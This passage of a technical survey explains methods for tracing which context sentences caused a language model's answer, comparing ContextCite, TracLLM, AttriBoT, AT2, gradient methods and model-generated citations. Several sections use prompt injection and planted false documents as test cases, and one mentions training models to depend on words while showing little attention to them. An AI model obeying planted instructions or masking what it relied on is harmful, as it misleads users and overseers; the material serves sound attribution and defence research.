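The penalty resolves this by favouring solutions in which most weights are zero, which are usually close to the truth if only a few sentences matter. Each sentence is present in some of the 32 runs and absent from the others, and two sentences will almost never share the same pattern by chance. If the answer's probability rises and falls with one sentence's pattern, that sentence is almost certainly responsible. In the ideal case of one decisive sentence and no noise, each well-chosen run would halve the number of candidates, so seven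 runs would be enough to pick one sentence out of 98. The number of runs needed depends mostly on how many sentences matter and grows only slowly with the length of the text.

In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect on the model's output. The results fell into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing the two sentences. The effect of removing both, measured in logits, was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a linear surrogate suits this case.

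To check that such cases are common, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal at least halved or doubled the probability of a statement, and found few of them even in long contexts. But this count uses leave-one-out, so it has the same flaw and finds no relevant sentences for the answer "June 2023". LASSO's accuracy is better evidence. When the number of runs was small, LASSO predicted the effects of new random removals more accurately than ordinary regression, which shouldn't happen if many sentences mattered.

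### The 2024 tests

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA, where the context is a whole Wikipedia article; HotpotQA; and CNN DailyMail, where the task is to summarise a news article. They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out and with methods that score sentences by the model's attention to them, the size of the gradient, or their similarity in meaning to the statement. They evaluated each method using the top-$k$ log-probability drop, for one, three and five sentences, and the linear datamodeling score.

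With just 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives throughout, and more runs improved it. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

Both measures favour methods that, like ContextCite, work by removing sentences. Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a document, is a more independent test because the cause of the output is known. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence or other unit of the context in more than 95% of cases.

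It did less well with the five copies that Wang and colleagues planted. Even with 500 runs, 72% to 90% of the passages it named contained planted text. A likely reason is that random removal deletes all five copies in only about one run in 32, and the answer stays the same in nearly all the others. Informative runs become rarer as a text repeats something more often.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried using the sentences that influenced an answer to check whether the answer was supported. They gave Llama-3-8B only the top-scoring sentences for its own answer and asked it whether the answer followed from them. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than asking with the full context. There is reason to doubt an answer if the sentences that led the model to it don't support it.

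### Sentences that matter only together

One score per sentence can't show whether either of two sentences is enough on its own or both are required. The table compares the two Harwick answers, using invented probabilities for "March 2022".

| | "June 2023" (S3 and S4) | "March 2022" (S1 and S2) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither sentence | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| With the first only | 0.89 | 0.05 |
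| With the second only | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| With both | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Shapley values | 0.43 and 0.42 | 0.375 and 0.375 |
| Interaction | −0.82 | +0.75 |

The Shapley values are similar in the two cases, although either sentence alone is enough for "June 2023" and "March 2022" needs both. A linear surrogate would also give both sentences in each pair a positive weight. The last row distinguishes the cases. It is the probability with both sentences, minus the probabilities with each one alone, plus the probability with neither. A negative value means the sentences overlap, and a positive value means they have an effect together that neither has alone.

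Calculating this for every pair is possible in a short text. With 98 sentences there are 4,753 pairs and 152,096 groups of three, and earlier methods that listed all the combinations could handle only about 20 inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extended the range to about 1,000. Like ContextCite, SPEX fits a formula to the results of many removals, but the formula has terms for combinations as well as for single sentences:

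$$\hat f(m) = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}} (-1)^{\langle m, k \rangle}\, \hat F(k)$$

Here $m$ lists which sentences are present, $k$ is a combination of sentences, and $\hat F(k)$ is the strength of that combination. The formula is a Fourier transform for yes-or-no inputs. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations, each of a few sentences, have much strength. It finds them without trying every combination by choosing which sentences to remove according to an error-correcting code, the kind used to reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. Here the message is the identity of an important combination.

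On HotpotQA, where the units were sentences, the combinations SPEX found agreed with the sentences people had marked as necessary. Across three datasets, its formula predicted the model's output up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. But a text with 100 units takes about 20,000 runs, which is impractical for explaining one answer from a large model.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many model runs as the earlier method, SPEX. It relies on the fact that when a group of inputs matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. When one member was dropped from each of the strongest combinations, more than 80% of the resulting groups were also among the strongest. Decision trees are good at finding these nested patterns because they split the data on one input and then on another. ProxySPEX removes inputs at random, trains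 a collection of trees to predict the results, and extracts the important combinations from the trees.

Butler and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences with Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over the datasets, it predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, which stopped improving as the runs increased. The evidence for nesting is narrower, since it comes from film reviews and image captions, not document-based question answering. The method also still needs many runs. By their formula, 98 sentences would take between about 1,300 and 5,200, compared with the 32 to 256 that ContextCite used. For most highlights that is hard to justify, since a linear surrogate would already have found S1 and S2, and the extra runs would add only that the model combined them.

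### AttriBoT: a cheaper leave-one-out

Other researchers have tried to make the existing scores cheaper. AttriBoT, by Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, approximates leave-one-out with several shortcuts:

- Reuse earlier work. A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting S4 changes nothing in how it processes S1 to S3. Storing those intermediate results saves about half of the computation in theory, and made the method 1.6 times as fast in practice.
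- Delete whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most.
- Let a small model stand in for the large one. The small model doesn't answer the question. It only computes how probable the large model's answer becomes as sentences disappear.

On HotpotQA, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model it replaced. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88. With the shortcuts combined, AttriBoT could be more than 300 times as fast as plain leave-one-out. Scoring an answer then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

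Liu and colleagues judged the result by how well it recovered the sentences that leave-one-out would pick for the large model. Even a perfect score would leave the Harwick problem unsolved. The paragraph shortcut also depends on that problem being rare, because it assumes that the effect of deleting a paragraph is about equal to the sum of its sentences' separate effects. This assumption held on HotpotQA, with a correlation of 0.97, but it fails for S3 and S4, whose separate effects add up to 0.03 while their joint effect is 0.85.

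A correlation of 0.94 means that small stand-in models mostly depend on the same sentences as large models, but someone debugging an answer may care most about the cases where they differ, such as when the large model misreads something that the small one wouldn't. It is safer to keep the small model's top ten sentences and score them again with the large model, though those ten included only 85% of the sentences that stood out for the large model.

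### TracLLM: searching by groups

TracLLM, Wang and colleagues' method, computes Shapley values faster by narrowing the search. To find the five most influential of 98 sentences, it would first split the text into eight blocks and compute a Shapley value for each. It would then keep the five highest-scoring blocks, cut each in half, score the ten halves, and repeat this until every block is a single sentence. With 20 random orders per round, this takes fewer than 1,000 runs instead of 1,960, and most of them use only a fraction of the text. The speedup grows with the length of the text. For a text of 40,000 words, divided into 100-word passages, ordinary Shapley sampling took 18 times as long as TracLLM.

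Wang and colleagues also changed how the scores are averaged. S2 contributes to "March 2022" only if S1 is already in the context, so it shows no gain in half of the orders, which lowers its average. TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of the gains, then takes each sentence's highest score from three methods: Shapley values, leave-one-out and testing each passage alone. The scores no longer add up to the joint effect, so one can't read them as shares of the credit, but this hardly matters for finding the sentence responsible for an output.

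The table shows results for two kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B, with five planted texts each. Precision is the share of named passages that were planted or contained planted text. Times are averages per answer.

| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Seconds | Precision, planted false documents | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, 5 orders (10 for false documents) | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
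| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 | 0.89 | 304 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |

TracLLM is about as accurate as the slower Shapley calculation, but the fastest method in the table is nearly as accurate in less than a fiftieth of the time. That method does well because each planted text was usually enough by itself to produce the output. In the trial with Bob's favourite phrase, where the two planted sentences worked only as a pair, TracLLM found 95% of the planted passages.

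TracLLM with exact Shapley values provably finds every responsible sentence, provided that it is allowed to name enough of them. The proof covers answers that appear exactly when all the responsible sentences are present, and answers that appear exactly when at least one is. "March 2022" roughly fits the first case and "June 2023" the second. Many ordinary statements fit neither, such as "It had been shut for more than two years", which needs S1 and either S3 or S4.

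### How few runs could ever be enough?

All of these methods save work by relying on patterns that usually hold. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues instead asked how many model calls it takes to estimate every leave-one-out value with guaranteed accuracy.

Their algorithm fades sentences out instead of deleting them. Each sentence $i$ has a setting $w_i$ between 0 (fully present) and 1 (gone), which controls how far the model can attend to it. The log-probability of the answer then becomes a smooth function $\phi(w)$, which one can expand around the full text:

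$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + \sum_i T^{(1)}_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} T^{(2)}_{ij} w_i w_j + \cdots$$

Deleting sentence $i$ alone means setting $w_i = 1$ and every other $w_j$ to 0, which leaves $\phi(0) + T^{(1)}_i + T^{(2)}_{ii}$ plus higher-order terms. A single gradient calculation gives all the first-order terms $T^{(1)}_i$ exactly. The second-order terms are harder to compute efficiently, because there are $n^2$ of them and the algorithm needs only the $n$ on the diagonal.

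To estimate the terms $T^{(2)}_{ii}$, the algorithm changes all the settings at once in a random direction $g$ and measures how the gradient responds. The response for sentence $i$ combines $T^{(2)}_{ij} g_j$ for every sentence $j$. Multiplying it by $g_i$ (strictly, by its complex conjugate) and averaging over many random directions cancels the terms with $j \neq i$ and leaves $T^{(2)}_{ii}$. The same method works for higher orders. Each measurement, called a sketch, covers every sentence, so the number of sketches needn't grow with the length of the text. The algorithm then estimates which sentences have the least reliable results and actually removes those sentences.

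The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. Let $\|T^{(r)}\|_F$ be the overall size of the terms of order $r$, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The model is stable if there is a function $\alpha$ such that, for every $B > 0$ and every $r \geq 1$,

$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

In other words, the higher-order terms have to shrink quickly. If they do, and $\alpha$ doesn't grow with the length of the text, the algorithm estimates all the leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with 99% probability, using a number of calls of the order of

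$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

or $n$ if that is smaller. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that learns about the model only through calls of this kind can do better, except by a constant factor. Adapting an earlier technique more directly would have taken about $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ calls.

With the constants in the proof, an error of $\varepsilon = 1/16$ and 99% confidence would take about 19,500 calls, so deleting sentences one by one would take fewer calls for any text shorter than 19,500 sentences. Such proofs tend to use generous constants, and the algorithm may need far fewer calls in practice, but nobody has shown that yet on a long text. Each sketch also takes more computation than an ordinary run.

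Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve invented news items and asked about a heat-sensitive coating described in the seventh. They computed the effect of the seventh item exactly and estimated the effects of the other eleven, all irrelevant to the question, using eight sketches per trial. The terms shrank over the four orders they measured, as stability requires, but the only important item was held in place, so the result is little evidence about texts in which several sentences interact. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and point out that with twelve items, removing each in turn may be faster. Even a perfect version of the method would return leave-one-out values, so it would still give S3 and S4 scores near zero.

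### Comparing the methods

Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and a fourth method on newer models, including Qwen3-32B. ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score for every model on all three main datasets, as expected, because it fits its weights to random removals. Removing the top-ranked segment had the largest effect with AttriBoT's rankings on both Qwen models, but with ContextCite's on Llama-3-8B. Exact leave-one-out always ranks first the segment whose removal has the largest effect, so AttriBoT's shortcuts probably made its ranking less accurate on Llama.

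A test based on answer accuracy ranked the methods differently. Trinh and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six passages of context. They measured how much of the accuracy gained from the context remained when the model saw only the top-ranked passages, and how much was lost when it saw only the other passages. TracLLM had the best combined score in seven of nine comparisons. But six passages have only 64 subsets, few enough to test directly, so the result doesn't show how well the methods would work on a long document. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also tended to give passages lower scores after the model had learned some of the passages' content through extra training.

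### What the methods need from the model

Most of these methods need to recalculate the probability of the model's original answer after changing the context. The table lists the requirements and the approximate number of runs for 98 sentences at the settings above.

| Method | What it needs | Runs for 98 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probability of a given answer | 99 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | Probability of a given answer | 1,960 |
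| ContextCite | Probability of a given answer | 32 to 256 |
| ProxySPEX | Probability of a given answer | 1,300 to 5,200 |
| TracLLM, Shapley part | Probability of a given answer, or only new answers | Up to 960 |
| AttriBoT with a stand-in | The answer, and a smaller related model | About 99, on the smaller model |
| Sketching | Gradients and control of attention | Eight sketches per trial in the test, with 12 items |

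Anyone can meet these requirements with an open-weight model. It is harder with closed commercial models, because their services typically return only text, sometimes with probabilities for the tokens just generated. Those probabilities don't include the probability of an earlier answer under a new context. Sketching also requires access to the model's weights.

Wang and colleagues work around the missing probabilities by having the model answer again after each removal and using a score called BLEU to measure how many words and phrases the new answer shares with the old one. This worked well in the trial with Bob's favourite phrase, where the planted answer was short and distinctive, but word overlap is a crude measure for ordinary answers. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "June 2023" from 0.90 to 0.60, the model will probably still write "June 2023" and the score won't change.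 If the model writes "in the summer of 2023" instead, the score drops sharply even though the meaning has barely changed.

The other option is to use a stand-in model, which needs only the text of the answer. But Liu and colleagues tested stand-ins only from the same family as the model they replaced, and the smaller models in a closed model's family are usually closed too. The company that runs the model has all the access it needs, so it can currently find out which sentences an answer came from much more easily than its customers can.

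## Can attention, gradients and hidden states identify the sentences that mattered?

Testing sentences by deleting them takes many runs of the model. A single run leaves a detailed record of how the model processed the text, and if that record shows which sentences mattered, producing highlights takes much less computation.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates the list in every layer. Information moves between tokens through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. For every token, each head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, and the weights set how much of each token's information the head passes on. As the model writes "June", for example, one head might put a weight of 0.3 on the word "June" in S3. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 sets of weights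 for every token it writes.

Gradients measure how much the answer's probability changes when the numbers representing a context token change slightly. Computing them requires a backward pass, which works through the model's calculations in reverse and takes more time and memory than an ordinary run.

Some methods match each answer token to the context tokens with the most similar hidden states. In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) object that this similarity doesn't show whether a context token influenced the answer. The hidden states for "June 2023" in the Harwick answer would probably resemble those for "June 2023" in both S3 and S4, whichever sentence the model had used.

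These signals all apply to tokens, so highlighting a sentence requires a rule for combining them. Suppose the seven words of S3 have an average weight of 0.03, and a rambling 30-word sentence has an average of 0.01. Summing the weights gives S3 0.21 and the long sentence 0.30, so the long sentence ranks first. Averaging them ranks S3 first, but it would also lower the score of a long sentence that contains one decisive word.

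### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common practice of shading words by their attention weights. They mainly used BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions. Their models used a single set of attention weights to combine the hidden states into a prediction. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

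Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out about which words mattered. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put the words in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For a BiLSTM on long film reviews, τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients, and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings order a little over two thirds of word pairs the same way, compared with half by chance. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before combining them, τ between attention and gradients was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the difference arises because the BiLSTM's hidden state for each word also contains information about its neighbours.

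Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, the model put a high weight on the word "waste", but a very different set of weights, centred on "was", gave almost the same prediction. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words determine the answer and moving attention away from them did change positive predictions.

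Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but reject the argument from altered weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models that copied the original's predictions while using different attention, though the weights could not be changed as much as in the earlier experiment. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.90 for the original.

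Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested whether the alternative weights were as informative as the original ones. They gave both to a simple classifier that reads each word in isolation and weights the words as instructed. On film reviews, it reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights also gave clearly better results on two other datasets, but on anemia records the alternative weights did just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter left two news datasets out of the comparison because attention hardly improved the original model's performance there. On one of them, giving every word the same weight lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960.

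Neither paper settles whether a heavily weighted word caused a prediction. The simple classifier's results show that such words tend to be informative about the label, but not that the original model relied on them. A second model with different attention may also work differently, so its existence doesn't prove that the first model's weights are misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention's usefulness as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advise caution about using it as a faithful one.

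*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with one attention mechanism. Chatbots are built on transformers, which have many, and the mixing that worried Jain and Wallace happens again in every layer. The hidden states at the end of S4 may already contain the date from S3, so a high weight on S4 could bring in information from S3. A low weight isn't conclusive either, since the same paper describes a method for training models to put little attention on certain words while still depending on them.

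### Learning which heads to use

In the tests of ContextCite, attention averaged over all heads worked nearly as well as deletion for one model and badly for another. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, think the averaging causes the problem, because heads have different functions. In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a football kicker's shortest field goal. One head puts high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the distances of the three kicks, while two others focus on apparently unrelated parts of the text.

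Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. The score of sentence $s_i$ is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ puts on sentence $s_i$, summed over the sentence's tokens and averaged over the answer's tokens. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the same for every text.

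Suppose one head gives S3 a weight of 0.30 and S5 (the market is held on Saturdays) a weight of 0.02. A second head, which always gives more weight to the end of the text, gives S3 0.02 and S5 0.40. A plain average of the two heads ranks S5 above S3, by 0.21 to 0.16. If the first head has a coefficient of 0.9 and the second 0.1, S3 ranks above S5, by 0.27 to 0.06.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from deletion experiments. For each of 2,000 training examples, they ran the model 32 times, each time blocking attention to randomly chosen parts of the context. They then adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the remaining parts tracked the probability of the original answer, on the same logit scale that ContextCite uses. This took about 64,000 runs, but it only has to be done once per model.

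Once AT2 is trained, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the system didn't store the attention weights and has to recalculate them. A gradient method needs at least one backward pass, which took more than eight times as long as AT2. ContextCite needs 32 runs or more for every answer. Including training, AT2 takes less total time than ContextCite after about 2,000 answers if ContextCite uses 32 runs per answer, and after about 250 answers if it uses 256.

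Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets of questions and news summaries. They measured the log-probability drop after removing the top five sentences, and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 beat both averaged attention and gradients, and did about as well as a ContextCite-style surrogate fitted to each answer with many ablations. Averaged attention again did poorly on the Phi model. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for sentences. (The researchers applied AT2 to models' written reasoning too.)

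Both measures are deletion tests, so they favour AT2, which was trained on deletions, over gradients and averaged attention, which were not. A more independent test kept only the top-ranked passages in HotpotQA and had the model answer again. The model's answers improved more with the passages AT2 chose than with those chosen by averaged attention or a 32-run surrogate, but this measures how useful the passages are, not whether they caused the first answer.

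AT2 also has limits that more training data won't remove. Like ContextCite, it can't show that "March 2022" needed S1 and S2 together. Attention also affects the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the model outputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, and probably attends to evidence for both. If the Harwick model gave substantial probability to both "June 2023" and "March 2022", AT2 might highlight S2 for the correct answer. AT2 can also miss backup evidence because its scores come from a run with the full text. If the model took the date only from S3, S4 could get a low score even though the model would have used it had S3 been missing.

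### Marking the evidence for a second attempt

Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SelfElicit*, use attention to improve answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the model the context and the question, and let it generate one token.
2. Score each sentence by the average attention its tokens receive at that moment, over all heads in the deeper half of the layers. Select every sentence that scores at least half as much as the top one.
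3. Put text markers around the selected sentences, tell the model that they mark important evidence, and have it answer from the beginning.

If S3 scores 0.030, S4 0.018 and S1 0.012, the cut-off is 0.015 and the method marks S3 and S4.

Liu and colleagues tested SelfElicit on six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, and reported gains of 5.0% to 11.7%. On HotpotQA, it raised the exact-match score of Llama-3.1-8B from 58.9 to 68.5. Marking the whole context raised the score only to 60.7, so the choice of sentences mattered. Asking the model to copy out the evidence first raised it to 66.3. Averaged over the four datasets, copying took 1.67 seconds per question, compared with 0.26 for SelfElicit and 0.22 for a plain answer.

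The selected sentences also resembled human choices. With the same model on HotpotQA, a randomly chosen sentence that people had marked as evidence scored higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one 91% of the time.

If a model answers better after sentences are marked, that doesn't show that those sentences drove its original answers. Liu and colleagues found that the deeper layers focus on the evidence even when the model answers wrongly. One question asks which South Australian city the cricketer Walter Giffen's suburb belongs to, and the model first answered "Norwood". SelfElicit used attention scores from the unmarked prompt to select a sentence saying that Norwood is a suburb of Adelaide, so the sentence had already received a lot of attention when the model answered wrongly. Once the sentence was marked, the model answered "Adelaide".

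The improvement is better evidence about the second attempt than about the first. When adding markers changes the answer, the change most likely comes through the sentences they enclose. Finding out what produced "Norwood" would require deleting sentences from the unmarked prompt and seeing which deletions made "Norwood" less likely. Highlighting the Adelaide sentence would still help someone reading the first answer, because it reveals the mistake.

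### Gradients from MIRAGE to HETA

Qi and colleagues' 2024 method, MIRAGE, first asks which words of the answer depended on the context at all. For each answer token, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the context, $P_{\text{ctx}}$, and without it, $P_{\text{no-ctx}}$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$m = \sum_{t} P_{\text{ctx}}(t)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(t)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(t)}$$

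Suppose that "June" and "May" are the only options. If "June" has a probability of 0.9 with the context and 0.1 without it, $m$ is 1.76. If the model can predict the date without the context, giving "June" a probability of 0.85, $m$ is only 0.01, and MIRAGE would normally not look for a source.

For the tokens that pass this test, MIRAGE finds the word the model would have written without the context, here "May". It then calculates the gradient of the difference in probability between "June" and "May" with respect to each context token. The tokens with the largest gradients determine which documents the system cites.

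On factual questions in five languages, MIRAGE's citations agreed with human labels 86.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best entailment baseline. The baseline required machine translation and an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. MIRAGE used 142 labelled examples to set its threshold, and without them its agreement was 83.4%. The annotators had judged whether each document supported the answer, so agreement with their labels is only weak evidence that MIRAGE found the documents that caused the model to give that answer.

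Gradients, like leave-one-out, can miss evidence that appears in more than one sentence. When S3 and S4 both give the date, a tiny change to either may have almost no effect on the output. More generally, the gradient can be zero even when a larger change would matter.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to fix this by also measuring curvature, or how the gradient itself changes. The score of context token $i$ for the next output token is

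$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ traces attention through the layers from token $i$ to the output, accounting for how much information each head passes on. $S_i$ is the curvature, and $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with token $i$ visible and with it masked. Pramanik and colleagues set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5. HETA is partly an ablation method because computing $I_i$ requires hiding each token and running the model again.

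Their most relevant test is activation patching. They took the tokens that each method ranked highest, replaced the internal signals passing from those tokens to the output with signals from a reference run, and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. The table gives the results for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters.

| Method | Correlation between ranking and patching effect | Top ten tokens with almost no effect |
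|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 12% |
| HETA without $M_i$ | 0.53 | 27% |
| Attention traced through the layers | 0.49 | 30% |
| Gradients | 0.41 | 35% |

The results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar. By this test, about a third of the tokens that attention or gradients rank highest have hardly any influence. The test is a good one, but other numbers in the paper raise doubts about the results. Pramanik and colleagues report scores between 4 and 5 on their own measure, which can't exceed 1 by its formula. They also report the same running time, 455 seconds per 1,000 examples, for texts of 512 and 1,024 tokens. That is less than half a second per example, which seems too short for masking hundreds of tokens one at a time.

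HETA scales poorly, even on the reported figures. Processing 1,000 examples of 2,048 tokens each, or a few pages of text, took 1,230 seconds. Approximating the curvature and splitting the text into overlapping 512-token windows cut this to 580 seconds and lowered the average removal score (AOPC) from 0.58 to 0.55. But splitting the text can miss evidence that matters only in combination with a sentence several pages away.

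### From a possible route to a cause

Attention is the only way for information to move from one token to another in a transformer, so if no head in any layer put any weight on S3, S3 couldn't have affected the answer. But weights are rarely exactly zero, and information can travel through other sentences, so even ruling a sentence out requires tracing every route. A high weight doesn't show that a sentence mattered, because later layers may not use what the head passed on, as seems to have happened with the Adelaide sentence. Gradients measure an effect on the output, but only for a change far smaller than removing a sentence.

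These signals can reduce the number of model runs needed to confirm by intervention which sentences caused the output. With 98 sentences, one could use AT2 to pick the five most promising and then run the model on all 32 combinations of keeping and deleting them, which takes no more runs than ContextCite's smallest setting. If S3 and S4 are both among the five, the results would show directly that either one is enough.

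## How do language models choose the sentences they cite themselves?

Deletion takes extra runs of the model, and attention and gradients require access to its internals. It is simpler to have the model name its own evidence, as the citation features sold by Anthropic and Cohere do. Systems attach evidence to an answer in three main ways. For the Harwick question, the steps would be:

1. Asking afterwards: the model answers "June 2023". A second prompt asks for the evidence, and the model copies out S3 or gives its number.
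2. Citing inline: the system numbers the sentences before the model reads them. The model writes a statement, adds "[3]", and goes on to the next statement.
3. Matching: the model answers and has no further role. A separate program compares the answer with the sentences of the text, by similarity of meaning or with an entailment model, and highlights the closest match.

Matching can use sources that the model was never given. In Schreieder and colleagues' survey, 58% of the approaches with external sources search for them before the model writes, and 18% search only afterwards.

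### Which citations could be faithful

Even an inline citation comes after the words it explains. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, describe the process as two draws from the same model. Let $h$ be everything the model has in front of it before a new statement: the context, the question, and the answer so far with its citations. The model first draws the statement $r$, then the citation $e$:

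$$r \sim p(\cdot \mid h), \qquad e \sim p(\cdot \mid h, r)$$

The model writes "[3]" after "June 2023", so the citation can't have influenced the date, though it can influence the next statement. But when the model writes "[3]", it can use the hidden states it computed while writing "June 2023", which may contain some information about where the date came from. An inline citation could therefore be faithful, but the model could also simply pick any sentence that contains the date. Wallat and colleagues likewise conclude that inline citations may be faithful but aren't guaranteed to be.

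The same applies to asking for citations afterwards, if the same model answers in the same conversation. Because the model processes text from left to right, a later question doesn't change the hidden states of the earlier answer. A different model, or the same model in a new conversation, can't access those states.

A matching program receives only the text and the finished answer, so, like the scores for support, it gives the same result whether the model took "June 2023" from S3 or recalled it from training. It will often be right, because the sentence that supports an answer is often the one the model used. But its choice can't depend on whether the model used that sentence, and Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. For the wrong answer "March 2022", a similarity program might well pick S1 because it contains the word "March". S1 did contribute to that answer,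 but the program would have picked it even if it hadn't.

### What each approach costs

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these approaches using one model, GLM-4, on long documents in English and Chinese. In the table, citation F1 combines recall and precision, with GPT-4o judging whether the citations support the answer. "Answer quality" is the answers' score as a percentage of GLM-4's score when it didn't have to cite anything.

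| Approach | Citation F1 | Answer quality | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite inline, reading the whole text | 65.4 | 95% | 169 |
| Cite inline, reading only retrieved sentences | 79.1 | 79% | 48 |
| Answer, then cite from the whole text | 57.3 | 100% | 147 |
| Answer, then cite from retrieved sentences | 62.8 | 100% | 48 |

Citing inline produced better-supported statements but usually made the answers worse. GPT-4o's answer score fell from 78.2 to 69.4, a larger drop than GLM-4's. When the models read only the retrieved sentences, their citations were short and precise, but answer quality fell by a fifth because the search missed relevant text. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) found a different trade-off, between how much of an answer has citations and how often those citations are correct. Search quality mattered most, whether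 citations were added inline or afterward.

### Quotations, marked-up text and sentence numbers

A model that quotes its evidence can misquote it, and copying out the full text with the evidence marked adds more chances for error. *SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) tested both formats by asking open-weight models to find the phrases that express emotion in transcribed speech. On single sentences, models of 14 to 32 billion parameters scored about 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) when they had to reproduce the sentence with asterisks around the phrases than when they quoted only the phrases. For models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, the gap was about 0.2. Any change to the wording scored zero, so the gap partly reflects copying errors rather than the choice of evidence. Choosing the evidence was also hard, since no model scored above 0.41 on five-sentence passages in either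 format.

A model can cite sentences by number instead of copying them. In *FiD-Ex*, Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2021) trained an early model that does this. They put a marker such as S1 or S2 before each sentence and trained T5 (220 million parameters) to output a label followed by the markers of its evidence, for example "False explanation: S2 explanation: S3". Software then looks up the sentences. For long passages, the model encodes the text in chunks, each together with the question, and combines the chunks when it writes the output.

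People had labelled the evidence in the training data. Using markers instead of writing the evidence out word by word raised agreement with the annotators (token F1) from 70.7 to 83.4 on FEVER and from 29.3 to 57.5 on film reviews. Accuracy on FEVER was 92.9% either way. The markers also prevented invented quotations, but not every error. Of 50 imperfect answers to yes-or-no questions, two cited a sentence number that didn't exist, and 22 others cited adequate evidence that differed from the annotators' choice.

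FiD-Ex gives its label before its sentence markers and is trained only to match human annotations. Lakhotia and colleagues say that comprehensiveness and sufficiency "do not apply" to their system because its purpose is to give users evidence for a prediction. That position is consistent, but it means the markers are meant to show only which sentences support the prediction, not which ones the model used to reach it.

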